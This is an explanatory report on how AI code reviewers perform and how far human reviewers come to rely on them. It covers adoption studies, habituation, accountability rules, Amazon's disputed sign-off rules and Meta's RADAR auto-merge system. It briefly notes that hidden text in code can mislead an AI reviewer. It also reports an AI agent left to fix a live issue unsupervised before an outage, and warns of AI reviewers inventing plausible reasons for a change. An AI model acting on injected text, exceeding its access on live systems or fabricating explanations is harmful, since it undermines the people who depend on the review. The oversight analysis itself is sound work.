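Whether that is a good result depends on how long developers take to dismiss a suggestion. A developer who needs one minute for each spends five minutes on unused suggestions for every one she adopts, which is worthwhile if the adopted one prevents a real bug. That rises to 50 minutes if each takes her ten.

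AI reviewers do better on defects in this comparison. Developers adopted about 5,500 of their suggestions for fixing defects, compared with about 330 from people. This 17-fold gap may overstate the difference in bugs found. A language model sorted the comments by their wording, and AI reviewers may describe small matters as defects. People may also describe a bug and leave the code's author to write the fix, which wouldn't count as a suggestion here.

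An AI reviewer can also be right when its suggestion isn't adopted. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that somebody had replied to. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem a different way, so the AI reviewer had presumably found something real. These figures may not apply to unadopted suggestions that got no reply, and at least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment.

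### What the adopted suggestions did to the code

Zhong and colleagues also measured how 3,467 adopted suggestions from people and 5,518 from AI reviewers changed the code. On average, every 100 adopted AI suggestions added about 24 lines of code, compared with about 9 for every 100 from people.

They also measured cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a piece of code. Adding one "if" raises it by one, and code with more paths is usually harder to understand and test. By the simplest of their measures, 100 adopted AI suggestions raised total complexity by about 4, while 100 adopted suggestions from people lowered it by about 6.

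These changes are small and aren't necessarily for the worse. If the online shop's code forgets to check whether a voucher has expired, the fix needs a new "if", which corrects the code but also makes it longer and more complex. About 38% of the AI reviewers' suggestions concerned defects, compared with 2% of those from people, who mostly suggested improvements to working code. That difference could explain part of the gap. The result also varied by product, and adopted suggestions from a tool called Greptile reduced complexity on average.

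The additions could accumulate, though, if a project adopts thousands of such suggestions. None of these measures shows whether the code still has a sensible overall design. Zhong and colleagues advise developers to check AI suggestions carefully before adopting them.

AI reviewers also commented on a narrower range of subjects. More than 95% of their comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. When people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. In answering, the author may discover a mistake that neither they nor the reviewer had seen. A project that relied only on AI reviewers of this kind would lose most of those exchanges.

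The comparison could be biased in either direction. Some comments from human accounts were probably written with AI. The projects chose when to use AI reviewers, and may have used them on different kinds of change from the ones people reviewed. The data end in November 2025, and the researchers couldn't tell which version of each tool wrote a comment, so current tools may do better.

### The studies compared

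None of these studies reports a count of escaped defects, so the last column of the table gives indirect signs where there are any.

| Study | Setting | Role of the AI reviewer | Waiting time | Human effort | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | One company, 802 developers | Reviewed most changes; later, some changes needed no human approval | Rose, then fell as more changes skipped human review; changes with human comments stayed slower than before | Load per reviewer doubled | Not measured; share of reverts fell slightly |
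| Newman and colleagues | One large company, 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses | Mostly commented or helped people review | Not measured; 68% said their own reviews were faster | Not measured; AI use not associated with less difficulty keeping up | Not measured; 78% said their reviews were better |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | Atlassian, over 1,900 repositories | Commented | Median completion time fell by 30.8% | People wrote 35.6% fewer comments; reviewing hours not reported | Not reported |
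| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | One company | Commented | Average time to close rose from 5 h 52 min to 8 h 20 min | Reviewing hours not reported | Not reported; most survey respondents saw better code quality |
| Zhong and colleagues | 300 open-source projects | Commented and suggested code | Not measured | Not measured in hours; five unadopted AI suggestions for each adopted one | Not measured |

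## Whether people trust AI reviews too little or too much

When an AI reviews a code change and a person approves it, the time saved depends on how much the person relies on the AI's review. A person who ignores the review or rechecks everything spends as long as before, while one who approves whatever the AI passes saves nearly all of the reviewing time but no longer checks the code.

### Trusting a comment and trusting a clean review

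Suppose the online shop receives 100 changes a month to its product pages and 100 to its voucher and refund code, and 10 changes in each group contain a defect. The AI reviewer catches 9 of the 10 defects in the product pages but only 3 of the 10 in the voucher and refund code. A human reviewer who reads a change carefully spends 30 minutes on it and catches 30% of the defects that remain, while one who skims spends 5 minutes and catches none.

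| How people respond to the tool | Hours a month | Defects that get past review |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and read everything carefully | 100 | 14.0 |
| Fix what it finds and read everything carefully | 100 | 5.6 |
| Fix what it finds and read only voucher and refund changes carefully | 58 | 5.9 |
| Fix what it finds and skim everything | 17 | 8.0 |

Skimming only the product pages saves 42 hours and lets through 0.3 more defects than reading everything. Skimming the voucher and refund code instead would save the same 42 hours but let through 7.7 defects. Reviewers can't tell which group to skim from the tool's overall recall of 60%. They can save time safely only if they base their trust on how reliable the tool is for the kind of change they are reviewing.

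Developers also have to judge the tool's comments and its clean reviews separately, because the reliability of a comment depends on the tool's precision, and that of a clean review mainly on its recall. They learn about precision every day, because false alarms waste their time, but they learn about recall only when a missed defect causes trouble and somebody traces it back to the review.

That can take a long time. In the earlier illustration, 7% of changes with a clean review were still defective. If a developer approves 20 changes with clean reviews, there is a 23% chance that all 20 are sound (0.93²⁰). If people trace only one defect in five back to its review, she has a 75% chance of hearing of no defects among the 20 (0.986²⁰), so her good experience is weak evidence about what the tool misses.

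Trębacz and colleagues favour precision over recall, which is a sensible remedy if people trust the tool's comments too little. But if the tool's comments are nearly always right, people may trust it more than its recall justifies when it finds no problems.

### How developers respond to the comments

In the survey of developers by Newman and colleagues, 89% of those asked how they responded to AI comments said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 4% said they mostly ignored them.

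In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied how developers handled 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 open-source Python repositories. They counted a comment as resolved if somebody on the project had marked its thread as resolved on GitHub.

| AI reviewer | Comments | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
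| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

These shares are far higher than the 16.6% of AI suggestions that developers adopted in the study by Zhong and colleagues, probably because a developer can resolve a thread without adopting the suggestion. They can do so after fixing the problem another way, or just to clear the thread from the page.

The ranking also doesn't show which tool deserves the most trust. About 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor concerned missing or faulty functions, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot commented more on documentation and alternative approaches. Developers resolved comments about maintainability somewhat more readily than comments about how the code works.

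Most of the 15,652 unresolved comments got no reply. Cynthia and colleagues categorized 470 that did. In 114 cases the developer had accepted the advice without marking the thread as resolved. In 112 the developer defended the code as a deliberate choice, and in 67 said the comment was wrong. The projects' most active contributors wrote 60% of the replies but 72% of those defending a deliberate choice, which suggests that the tools often lacked knowledge that regular contributors had.

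The researchers then looked for features that made a comment useful, meaning that a person resolved it or reported acting on it. The strongest feature was replacement code that the developer could apply directly. 75.5% of comments with such code were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without it. Length, clarity and conciseness made little difference.

Together, the features predicted usefulness poorly. Given one useful comment and one unused one, the statistical model would identify the useful one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Factors the researchers didn't measure, such as whether the comment was correct, probably mattered more. Ready-made code also makes a suggestion easier to accept, whether or not the suggestion is right.

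### Rejecting a comment isn't always too little trust

CodeRabbit, another widely used AI reviewer, was received less favorably. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that received a reply, from 239 open-source projects between the tool's release in September 2023 and September 2025. A language model sorted the replies into categories that the researchers had developed by reading a sample.

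| Developer's response | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment | 36.4% |
| Raised it with a colleague | 7.3% |
| Rejected it as a false alarm | 24.4% |
| Rejected it because the code was a deliberate trade-off or a matter of preference | 23.6% |
| Rejected it as redundant or outside the scope of the change | 8.3% |

The total rejection rate of 56.3% may not hold for CodeRabbit's comments in general, because only 9% of them got a reply. Developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, and others may ignore the comment. The sorting rules may also inflate the rate, since any reply that was neither an acceptance nor a question to a colleague counted as a rejection. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years, so newer versions may do better.

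Many of these rejections were probably correct. A developer who rejects a false alarm trusts the tool as much as she should. One developer also had a good reason to turn down a request for error handling, since the code was only a prototype.

Developers trust AI reviews too little when they reject comments that are correct and important. Counting those rejections would require an independent check of the rejected comments, but both studies relied on the developers' own replies. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a program might keep requesting pages forever, and the developer replied that the server would signal when to stop. That may well be true, but it depends on how the server behaves, which the researchers didn't test.

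The studies do show why developers keep checking AI reviews. About a quarter of the replies to CodeRabbit dismissed a false alarm, and developers can't know which comments are false until they check them.

### Too much and too little trust in the same review

A controlled experiment found signs of both problems at once. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, took six small programs, each in a Java and a Python version, and planted 48 problems in them. They then had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews under three conditions:

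- The developer reviewed the program without help.
- The developer started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4.
- The developer started from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developer that it was automatic.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the problems it reported. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not find more of the serious ones. Developers given either kind of review mostly commented on the places it pointed to, while those working alone commented on much more varied places.

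Neither kind of review saved time, because developers had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code. Even the complete review didn't help, since they couldn't tell that it was complete.

So they checked what the review reported but seldom looked for what it had missed. That is reasonable if the tool has low precision and high recall. OpenAI's tool tends toward high precision and low recall. With a tool like that, a reviewer would do better to accept most comments quickly and spend her time on the rest of the code.

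The experiment used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, and programs of at most 528 lines. It had only 24 reviews per condition, so it could have missed a modest saving in time. Only about 14 of the planted problems were functional defects, and the rest concerned maintainability. The developers also had no other changes waiting for review. If they had, they might have skipped the checking that used up the time, which would make the review faster but less safe.

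### Whether reviewers become less careful with experience

In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied how reviewers' behaviour changed as they reviewed more pull requests written by coding agents. They analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people in open-source projects over seven months, mostly in 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. They compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

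| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

(The remaining reviews contained only comments.) When the researchers split each person's reviews into two halves instead, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

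Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates. Reviewers may have learned that agents' code deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them to approve more, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most.

That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because people usually write fewer comments when they approve a change. If approvals never carried comments, the other 72% of early reviews must have averaged 1.4 comments each. If that rate held, the rise in approvals alone would have cut the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, almost as low as the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues found. Some approvals do carry comments, so the real effect is smaller, but it could account for much of the decline. The number of words fell by 28%,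 and this effect could explain a drop of at most 20%, so reviewers may also have put in less effort.

Better code is another possible explanation. All four of the main coding agents were updated during the period, and Yu and colleagues say they had no direct measure of code quality. They tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time and found that experience mattered more. But the two effects are hard to separate because experience and time always increase together for each reviewer, and half of the reviewers had written 17 reviews or fewer.

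Reviewers might also have become better at using the agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had given the agent the task. These developers learn which tasks to give the agent and how to describe them. Their approval rates would rise with experience even if they read every change as carefully as before.

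A comparison with code written by people rules out the possibility that reviewers became more lenient overall, but not these other explanations. In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for agents' pull requests than for people's, partly because the rate for people's had fallen to 29.1%. Both changes could have happened because developers started giving the easy tasks to agents.

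*3100 Opinions* reports a trend in the opposite direction. The share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for people's pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. (The higher averages reported earlier from the same paper give every project equal weight.) Both trends could be real, since a project can review more changes while giving each one less attention. Yu and colleagues' data also end around when unreviewed merges were most common. *3100 Opinions* warns that such trends can reverse when researchers make different but equally defensible analytical choices.

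### From trusting AI authors to trusting AI reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* is about how people review AI-written code, so it doesn't measure how much they rely on AI reviews. At most, it suggests that people's scrutiny changes as they get used to AI and that good experiences may lead them to check less.

Reliance on AI reviews could grow faster than reliance on coding agents. Someone reviewing an agent's code has to open it, and she sometimes finds a mistake that reminds her to be careful. If an AI reviewer finds no problems, she has a reason not to look at the code, so she may never see the mistakes that would make her trust the reviewer less. But frequent false alarms could keep her sceptical of the tool in general.

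Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and warn that teams may come to see a clean review as a guarantee, when the tool is only one of several safeguards. They don't report seeing this at OpenAI, and they say that fewer merged changes have needed a bug fix afterwards, though they give no figures. The warning still carries some weight, because OpenAI sells the tool and has little to gain from raising the concern.

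A CodeRabbit-funded LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe suggests that many teams could be at risk. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

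In the survey that produced the 47% figure, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Microsoft's reviewers already struggled to understand unfamiliar code long before AI wrote any of it. CodeRabbit sells a separate reviewer, so it benefits from a finding that companies let agents check their own work.

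According to Kerner, 74% of respondents always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags. This check can catch false alarms, but not defects that the tool missed. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, so most have no regular way of learning that they trusted a clean review too much.

### Making comments worth believing

A company can reduce wasted checking by improving the comments. Better detection probably won't be enough, because 42% of the rejections in the replies to CodeRabbit were of valid comments that the developer didn't want. That share grew over the two years as the share of invalid comments fell. Written instructions about a project's conventions and deliberate trade-offs might prevent some of these comments, though Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

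They tested a filter that predicts which comments developers will reject. The best version reached an F1 score of 76%. Such a filter would save time but, like Atlassian's, it could learn to hide accurate warnings that developers wrongly reject.

A company could find wrongly rejected comments by asking an engineer who knows the relevant code to check a sample of the rejections. If 10 out of 50 describe real defects, developers are rejecting too many. Sorting the sample by subject might show that they are right to dismiss comments about style but too quick to dismiss those about refunds.

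### Keeping the human check real

To keep reviewers attentive, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating them, looking into long runs of approvals, and showing each reviewer how her approval rate has changed alongside later defects, but they tested none of these. Rotation has a drawback, because reviewers write more useful comments on code they know. An attentive reviewer can also produce a long run of approvals. If she rightly approves 90% of the changes she sees, she has a 35% chance of approving any given ten in a row (0.9¹⁰).

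Reviewers could also read a change before seeing the AI's comments, so that the comments don't influence where they look. Developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred getting the AI review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Reading the change first also uses up some of the time that the AI review was meant to save.

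A company needs to know how attentive its reviewers are before it chooses a remedy. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) among the effects on reviewers that still need controlled and field studies.

A company could measure whether its reviewers trust AI reviews too much by planting known defects, as Tufano and colleagues did. It could take old defects that its AI reviewer had missed, add them to new changes and count how many the human reviewers catch. The system would have to block the merge until somebody removed the planted defect.

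Planting defects gives an answer much sooner than waiting for natural ones. If 7% of changes with a clean review are defective, the shop would need about 1,400 such changes to get 100 defects, and it wouldn't know where most of the defects were. With planted defects, it needs only 100 changes.

To separate reliance on the AI from ordinary inattention, the shop could take 200 changes with planted defects, show reviewers a clean AI review on a random 100, and hide it on the other 100. If reviewers caught 30 defects without the AI review and 15 with it, the clean reviews would have halved their catch rate. The true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 26 percentage points, but chance alone would be unlikely to explain the result.

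None of these studies tried this in a working company. Reviewers who know about the planted defects might read more carefully than usual, which would be welcome, but the results would then overstate how well they normally review. The shop would also need separate results for each kind of change, since a reviewer might pay close attention to refunds and very little to product pages. Testing three kinds of change with the same accuracy would take about 600 planted defects, so a small team might have to limit the test to its payment code.

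## Who is responsible for a change, and which changes still need a person

Even if the online shop planted defects and its reviewers caught very few of them, the reviewers' names would still be on every approval. When a voucher mistake reaches customers, people asking who was responsible may mean who can explain the change, who could have stopped it, or who has to bear the consequences. When a colleague reads every change, the author and reviewer usually share these responsibilities, but AI review can separate the responsibilities from one another.

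### What an AI reviewer can be responsible for

An AI reviewer can help a lot with explaining what a change does. If a customer complains about a delivery charge, for example, the reviewer can trace the order through the code in minutes. It is less reliable at explaining why the shop wanted the change, unless somebody wrote the reason down. A plausible but invented reason is worse than none, because the shop may act on it. Human authors can't always explain their changes either, as many developers told Newman and colleagues.

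A company can give an AI reviewer the authority to stop a change and can later withdraw that authority. Somebody has to be able to overrule the tool, or a false alarm could block an urgent repair. Text hidden in the code can mislead an AI reviewer, so the tool shouldn't be the only check able to stop a change to payment code. Anthropic left approval to people when it launched its own AI review tool.

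Bearing the consequences means refunding customers, paying compensation, losing a job or getting up at night to repair the checkout. An AI reviewer can do none of this. The obstacle is probably that it lacks the money and legal identity that a company has. Ronacher argues that machines will never be able to carry responsibility as long as they aren't sentient, but companies aren't sentient either, and courts regularly hold them liable. The seller of an AI reviewer could promise to pay for the defects its tool misses, but then the seller would bear the consequences.

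Ronacher also compares programmers with weavers. Once factories made cloth, the factory replaced a bad piece and the individual weaver no longer answered for it. He thinks software could change in the same way, though he doesn't see how. Many employed developers are already partly in the weaver's position, because their company pays the refunds when they write a faulty line. Volunteers on open-source projects have no employer to pay for their mistakes.

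### A name on code that nobody read

Suppose a senior developer at the shop approves 40 agent-written changes a day without reading them, and 1% contain a serious defect. Over 20 working days, about eight serious defects go out under her name. She can't explain them, and although she has the authority to block changes, she doesn't know which ones to block. Her approval mainly gives the shop somebody to blame, and it can discipline her, but punishing her afterwards doesn't prevent defects if she had no way of finding them.

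The risk of blame might make her read the code if she had the time, but at 30 minutes each, 40 changes would take her 20 hours a day. If she approved only the changes she had time to read, the others would wait and the shop would have a review queue again.

A better defence is that people often answer for work they haven't inspected. A head of engineering is responsible for thousands of lines of code she will never see, which is reasonable because she decides who writes them, which tests they must pass and how quickly the team can undo a mistake. An approver who has checked the specification and a few worked examples, such as a £55 order with a £10 voucher, could be in a similar position without reading the code. She can explain what the change is for and stop it if the examples are wrong. The approval record should then show that she checked the specification and examples but not the code,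 so that nobody later assumes she reviewed the code.

### What three sets of rules require

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line to a change. Contributors use that line to certify that they have the legal right to submit the code. The person who submits a change must review all the AI-generated code in it, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

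The rule requires a human reviewer, but that reviewer is the person submitting the code, so it doesn't add an independent check. AI-assisted changes must also go through the kernel's standard process, in which maintainers decide what to accept. Contributors can use an AI reviewer, but they must sign off on the code themselves.

The rule is hard to enforce because maintainers can't see whether a contributor has read her code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Sasha Levin offered to write the policy down but didn't commit to enforcing it. The version in the Linux 7.0 kernel documentation also had contributors name the AI tool they used.

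The project's instructions for AI tools that look for bugs are easier to check, because a maintainer can run a demonstration of a bug, whereas a signature only identifies the person to ask. For any bug that isn't trivial, the tool must try to produce such a demonstration, and it must state anything it couldn't test. It must never send a report itself.

Audit rules are more concerned with the authority to stop a change. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to maintain controls over their financial reporting. The Act doesn't prescribe code review, but companies commonly require somebody other than the author to approve changes to programs that feed data into the accounts. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe a system that merges many changes without a human reviewer but excludes all code that falls under the Act. They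 don't say whether auditors insisted on this or Meta chose it. Requiring a person is sensible either way, because the control exists partly to stop one employee from altering the accounts unseen, and an AI reviewer would be a weak barrier if that employee could write its instructions.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) sets out when businesses are liable for damage that defective products cause to people. According to a summary by the European Parliament, it extends the definition of a product to software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers.

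The directive doesn't require anyone to review code. A human review isn't a defence in itself either, because liability under the directive doesn't depend on whether the maker was careless. If faulty software makes a boiler overheat and burn somebody, the maker can be liable whether two engineers read the faulty line, an AI reviewer passed it or nobody looked. Other laws deal with losses such as a wrong delivery charge. The directive could still lead companies to review more code, because it raises the potential cost of a dangerous defect.

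### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the press reported that Amazon had begun to require senior engineers to approve some AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies it.

After several outages of its shopping site, Amazon reportedly planned to require a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays the Financial Times' account of an email about the rule from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce systems. Amazon told Fortune, which published Rogelberg's article, that these engineers need no such approval. In the outage on 5 March, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at 6.3 million orders that day and 120,000 in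 an outage three days earlier.

The causes are also in dispute. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the previous year's third quarter, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Both accounts may be partly right, because the document covered months of incidents and Amazon's reply covers outages within a single week.

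If Amazon's account is correct, a rule about AI-written code would not have covered the incident. A senior engineer reviewing the change might have known that the wiki was out of date, but the rule would have required that review only if it also covered changes an engineer made on an AI tool's advice. That could now be nearly every change, as it was at the company He and colleagues studied.

Senior sign-off also takes a lot of senior engineers' time. If a team has two senior engineers and eight others who each submit two changes a day, the seniors would have 16 changes to approve daily. At 30 minutes per change, each senior would spend four hours a day on approvals.

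Amazon seems to have adopted a measure based on the importance of the system. Canadian Occupational Safety reports that for 90 days, engineers needed additional approvals and fuller documentation to change about 335 critical retail systems, including ordering and payments. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The measure fits with Amazon's denial, because the extra approvals would apply whether or not an engineer had used AI.

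An earlier disruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, led to a similar remedy. In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending went down in one region. Amazon blamed an engineer's misconfigured access permissions and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. But a senior employee told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by The Stack, that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention and that the result was "entirely foreseeable". On either account, reviewing code wouldn't have been enough, because the damage came from what a person or an AI agent was able to do to a live system.

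In October, Amazon's engineering leaders told staff that engineers should answer for long-term outcomes. Their memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures. Judging reviewers by outcomes instead of counts is good advice for approvals, since a reviewer whose manager counts her reviews has a reason to skim. But the leaders also acknowledge that outcomes take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends, so a careless approval may not come to light until long afterwards.

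### A text correction and a payment change

Amazon's extra approvals are a simple form of risk-based routing, which sends a change to a person only if a mistake in it could do enough harm. As before, a human review is worthwhile when the expected loss it avoids, p × r × D, exceeds its cost.

The online shop might make these estimates for a correction to the wording of a product page and a change to how it charges cards:

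| | Text correction | Payment change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious defect (p) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance that a person catches it (r) | 50% | 30% |
| Harm if it reaches customers (D) | £200 | £50,000 |
| Expected loss avoided | £0.10 | £300 |
| Cost of a human review, including delay | £10 | £60 |

A person should review the payment change and leave the text correction to the automatic checks, even though she is more likely to spot a given defect in the text. Rough estimates are enough to support this conclusion, because the harm from a bad text correction would have to be 100 times as large before human review was worthwhile.

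This depends on the label being right. Suppose a developer replaces "GBP" with "pounds" in a file of on-screen text. The system labels the change a text correction, so no person reads it. But the payment code also sends that entry to the bank as the currency to charge, so every card payment starts to fail. The estimate of £0.10 was accurate for text corrections but didn't apply to this change, because it affected payments.

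A few wrong labels can cancel the savings from routing. Skipping human review saves £9.90 on each real text correction (£10 − £0.10) and loses £240 on each payment change labelled as one (£300 − £60). If q is the share of "text corrections" that are really payment changes, the savings and losses balance when:

9.90 × (1 − q) = 240 × q

This gives a q of about 4%, so if more than one in 25 of the changes with this label affects payments, the shop would do better to have people review them all. If a payment defect would cost £500,000 instead of £50,000, the limit drops to about one in 300.

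The shop could estimate the share of wrong labels by having a person read a random sample. If she reads 75 "text corrections" and none affects payments, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true share is below one in 25. To be equally confident that it is below one in 300, she would have to read about 900 and again find none.

The same arithmetic applies when the shop is unsure whether a change only corrects text. Sending a person a change that turns out to be only a text correction wastes just £9.90, so the shop should send any change with more than a 4% chance of affecting payments.

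If the coding agent assigns the label, routing has the same weakness as Monperrus's exceptions that rely on agents to flag risky changes. A fixed list of payment files avoids this weakness, but it would have missed the text file containing the currency. The shop could automatically add every file that the payment code reads to the list.

### How Meta chooses which changes to review

Meta's system, RADAR, is a much larger attempt at the same thing. Adams and colleagues built it because changes were arriving faster than people could review them. Over a year, the average change merged by a person grew by 105.9% in significant lines, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes to AI agents. If both increases apply to the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code (2.059 × 1.51). The share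 of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

RADAR first checks who or what wrote the change, because each kind of author has its own conditions for merging without a human review.

| Author | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| A program that makes the same fixed edit in many places | People approve the program once, and its changes then need no individual AI review |
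| A language model making similar edits in many places | Each change needs a low risk score and a pass from an AI reviewer |
| An AI agent following a stored set of instructions (a runbook) | The same, plus a clean record for that runbook over 60 days and a daily limit |
| A person | A suitable role and a team on call, a risk score among the lowest 5% by default, a pass from an AI reviewer and then a stricter set of checks |

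A machine-learning model scores each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident, a failure that affects the live service. A limit of 5% lets through only the safest 5% of changes. Runbooks with a good record get a limit of 50%, and other AI sources get 20%. Each part of the company can adjust its limits, and one has effectively switched off the score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

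The AI reviewer looks for changes of known safe types, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and for warning signs such as logic errors or security holes. To approve a change, it must find no warning signs and rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Everything else goes to a person. In the shop's example, the AI reviewer might notice what "GBP" does even if the risk score didn't reflect it, which is a good reason to use both.

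Meta has also kept people responsible in some respects. A person whose change skips review must belong to a team that is on call when things break, so her team bears some of the consequences. Automated changes wait for a set time before merging, and a person can still reject them but has no particular reason to look at them. Up to 25,000 changes a day go through RADAR, so people probably look at few of them.

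### How much Meta's results prove

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. The median time a change spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than with human review. (Adams and colleagues also report that the total time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than three or four times as long.)

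These figures are impressive for a system in daily use, but they don't show that AI review is as safe as human review, because RADAR selects the safest changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. In that example, before any AI review, the average flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the average unflagged one. The stricter limits and the excluded types of code would widen this gap.

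The rates also include all the changes that RADAR reviewed, even the roughly 200,000 that it didn't merge. If every incident came from the changes it did merge, those changes would still have only about one thirty-first of the incident rate of other changes, instead of one fiftieth.

Experts at Meta also examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If so, sending those changes to people would have achieved little. But it is hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have caught, and the experts' conclusion doesn't cover defects that never caused an incident.

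Meta later raised the limit on the risk score from 25% to 50%, and Adams and colleagues say that RADAR then approved more changes while safety stayed stable. They give the approval rate after the limit was raised, 60.31%, but not the rate before, and they did no statistical tests. Other parts of the system may also have changed at the same time. A stronger test would also send a random half of the changes that qualify for automatic merging to human reviewers. Production incidents are rare among these changes, so Meta would need a very large sample, which it could get at 25,000 changes a day.

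The results are better evidence that a company can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause problems. For these changes, p is so small that human review is hardly ever worth the reviewer's time, even if people are better reviewers. Copying Meta's limits would be risky for the online shop, which has no risk model trained on years of its own incidents and probably has weaker tests.

### Fewer submissions or automatic merging

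Ronacher would rather reduce the number of incoming changes. His example is Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust and sometimes pauses contributions. He argues that people will stay accountable for what they release, so they have to understand it, and they can understand only a limited amount.

Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, would match the review to the kind of change rather than limit the number of changes. He would automatically merge updates to outside software packages that pass the tests and security scans, spot-check changes that only reorganise code, and save careful review for changes that alter behaviour or are hard to undo. He runs Mergify, which sells merge automation, so he has an interest in this answer. He reports that pull requests per engineer at Mergify rose from 1.3 a day in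 2023 to 2.7 in 2026, but gives no figures on defects in the changes merged automatically.

The two remedies have different drawbacks. Suppose a team has 10 hours a day to review 32 changes. Half are low-risk and take 20 minutes each, and the other half are riskier and take 40.

- With a limit on submissions alone, the team could review 20 changes a day and would have to cap submissions at 16 to keep the average delay to a quarter of a day.
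- With automatic merging alone, people would get only the 16 riskier changes, but at 40 minutes each they could review just 15, so the queue would still grow.
- With both, the team could accept 22 changes a day, merge 11 automatically and review the other 11 with the same quarter-day delay.

Combining a limit with risk labels gets more changes through than a limit alone, provided the labels are right. A limit alone is safer for a team that can't yet tell which changes are dangerous, because it doesn't need the labels, but the team has to turn some work away. A company can turn away its least valuable work, but a project that closes pull requests from strangers will also lose some good contributors.

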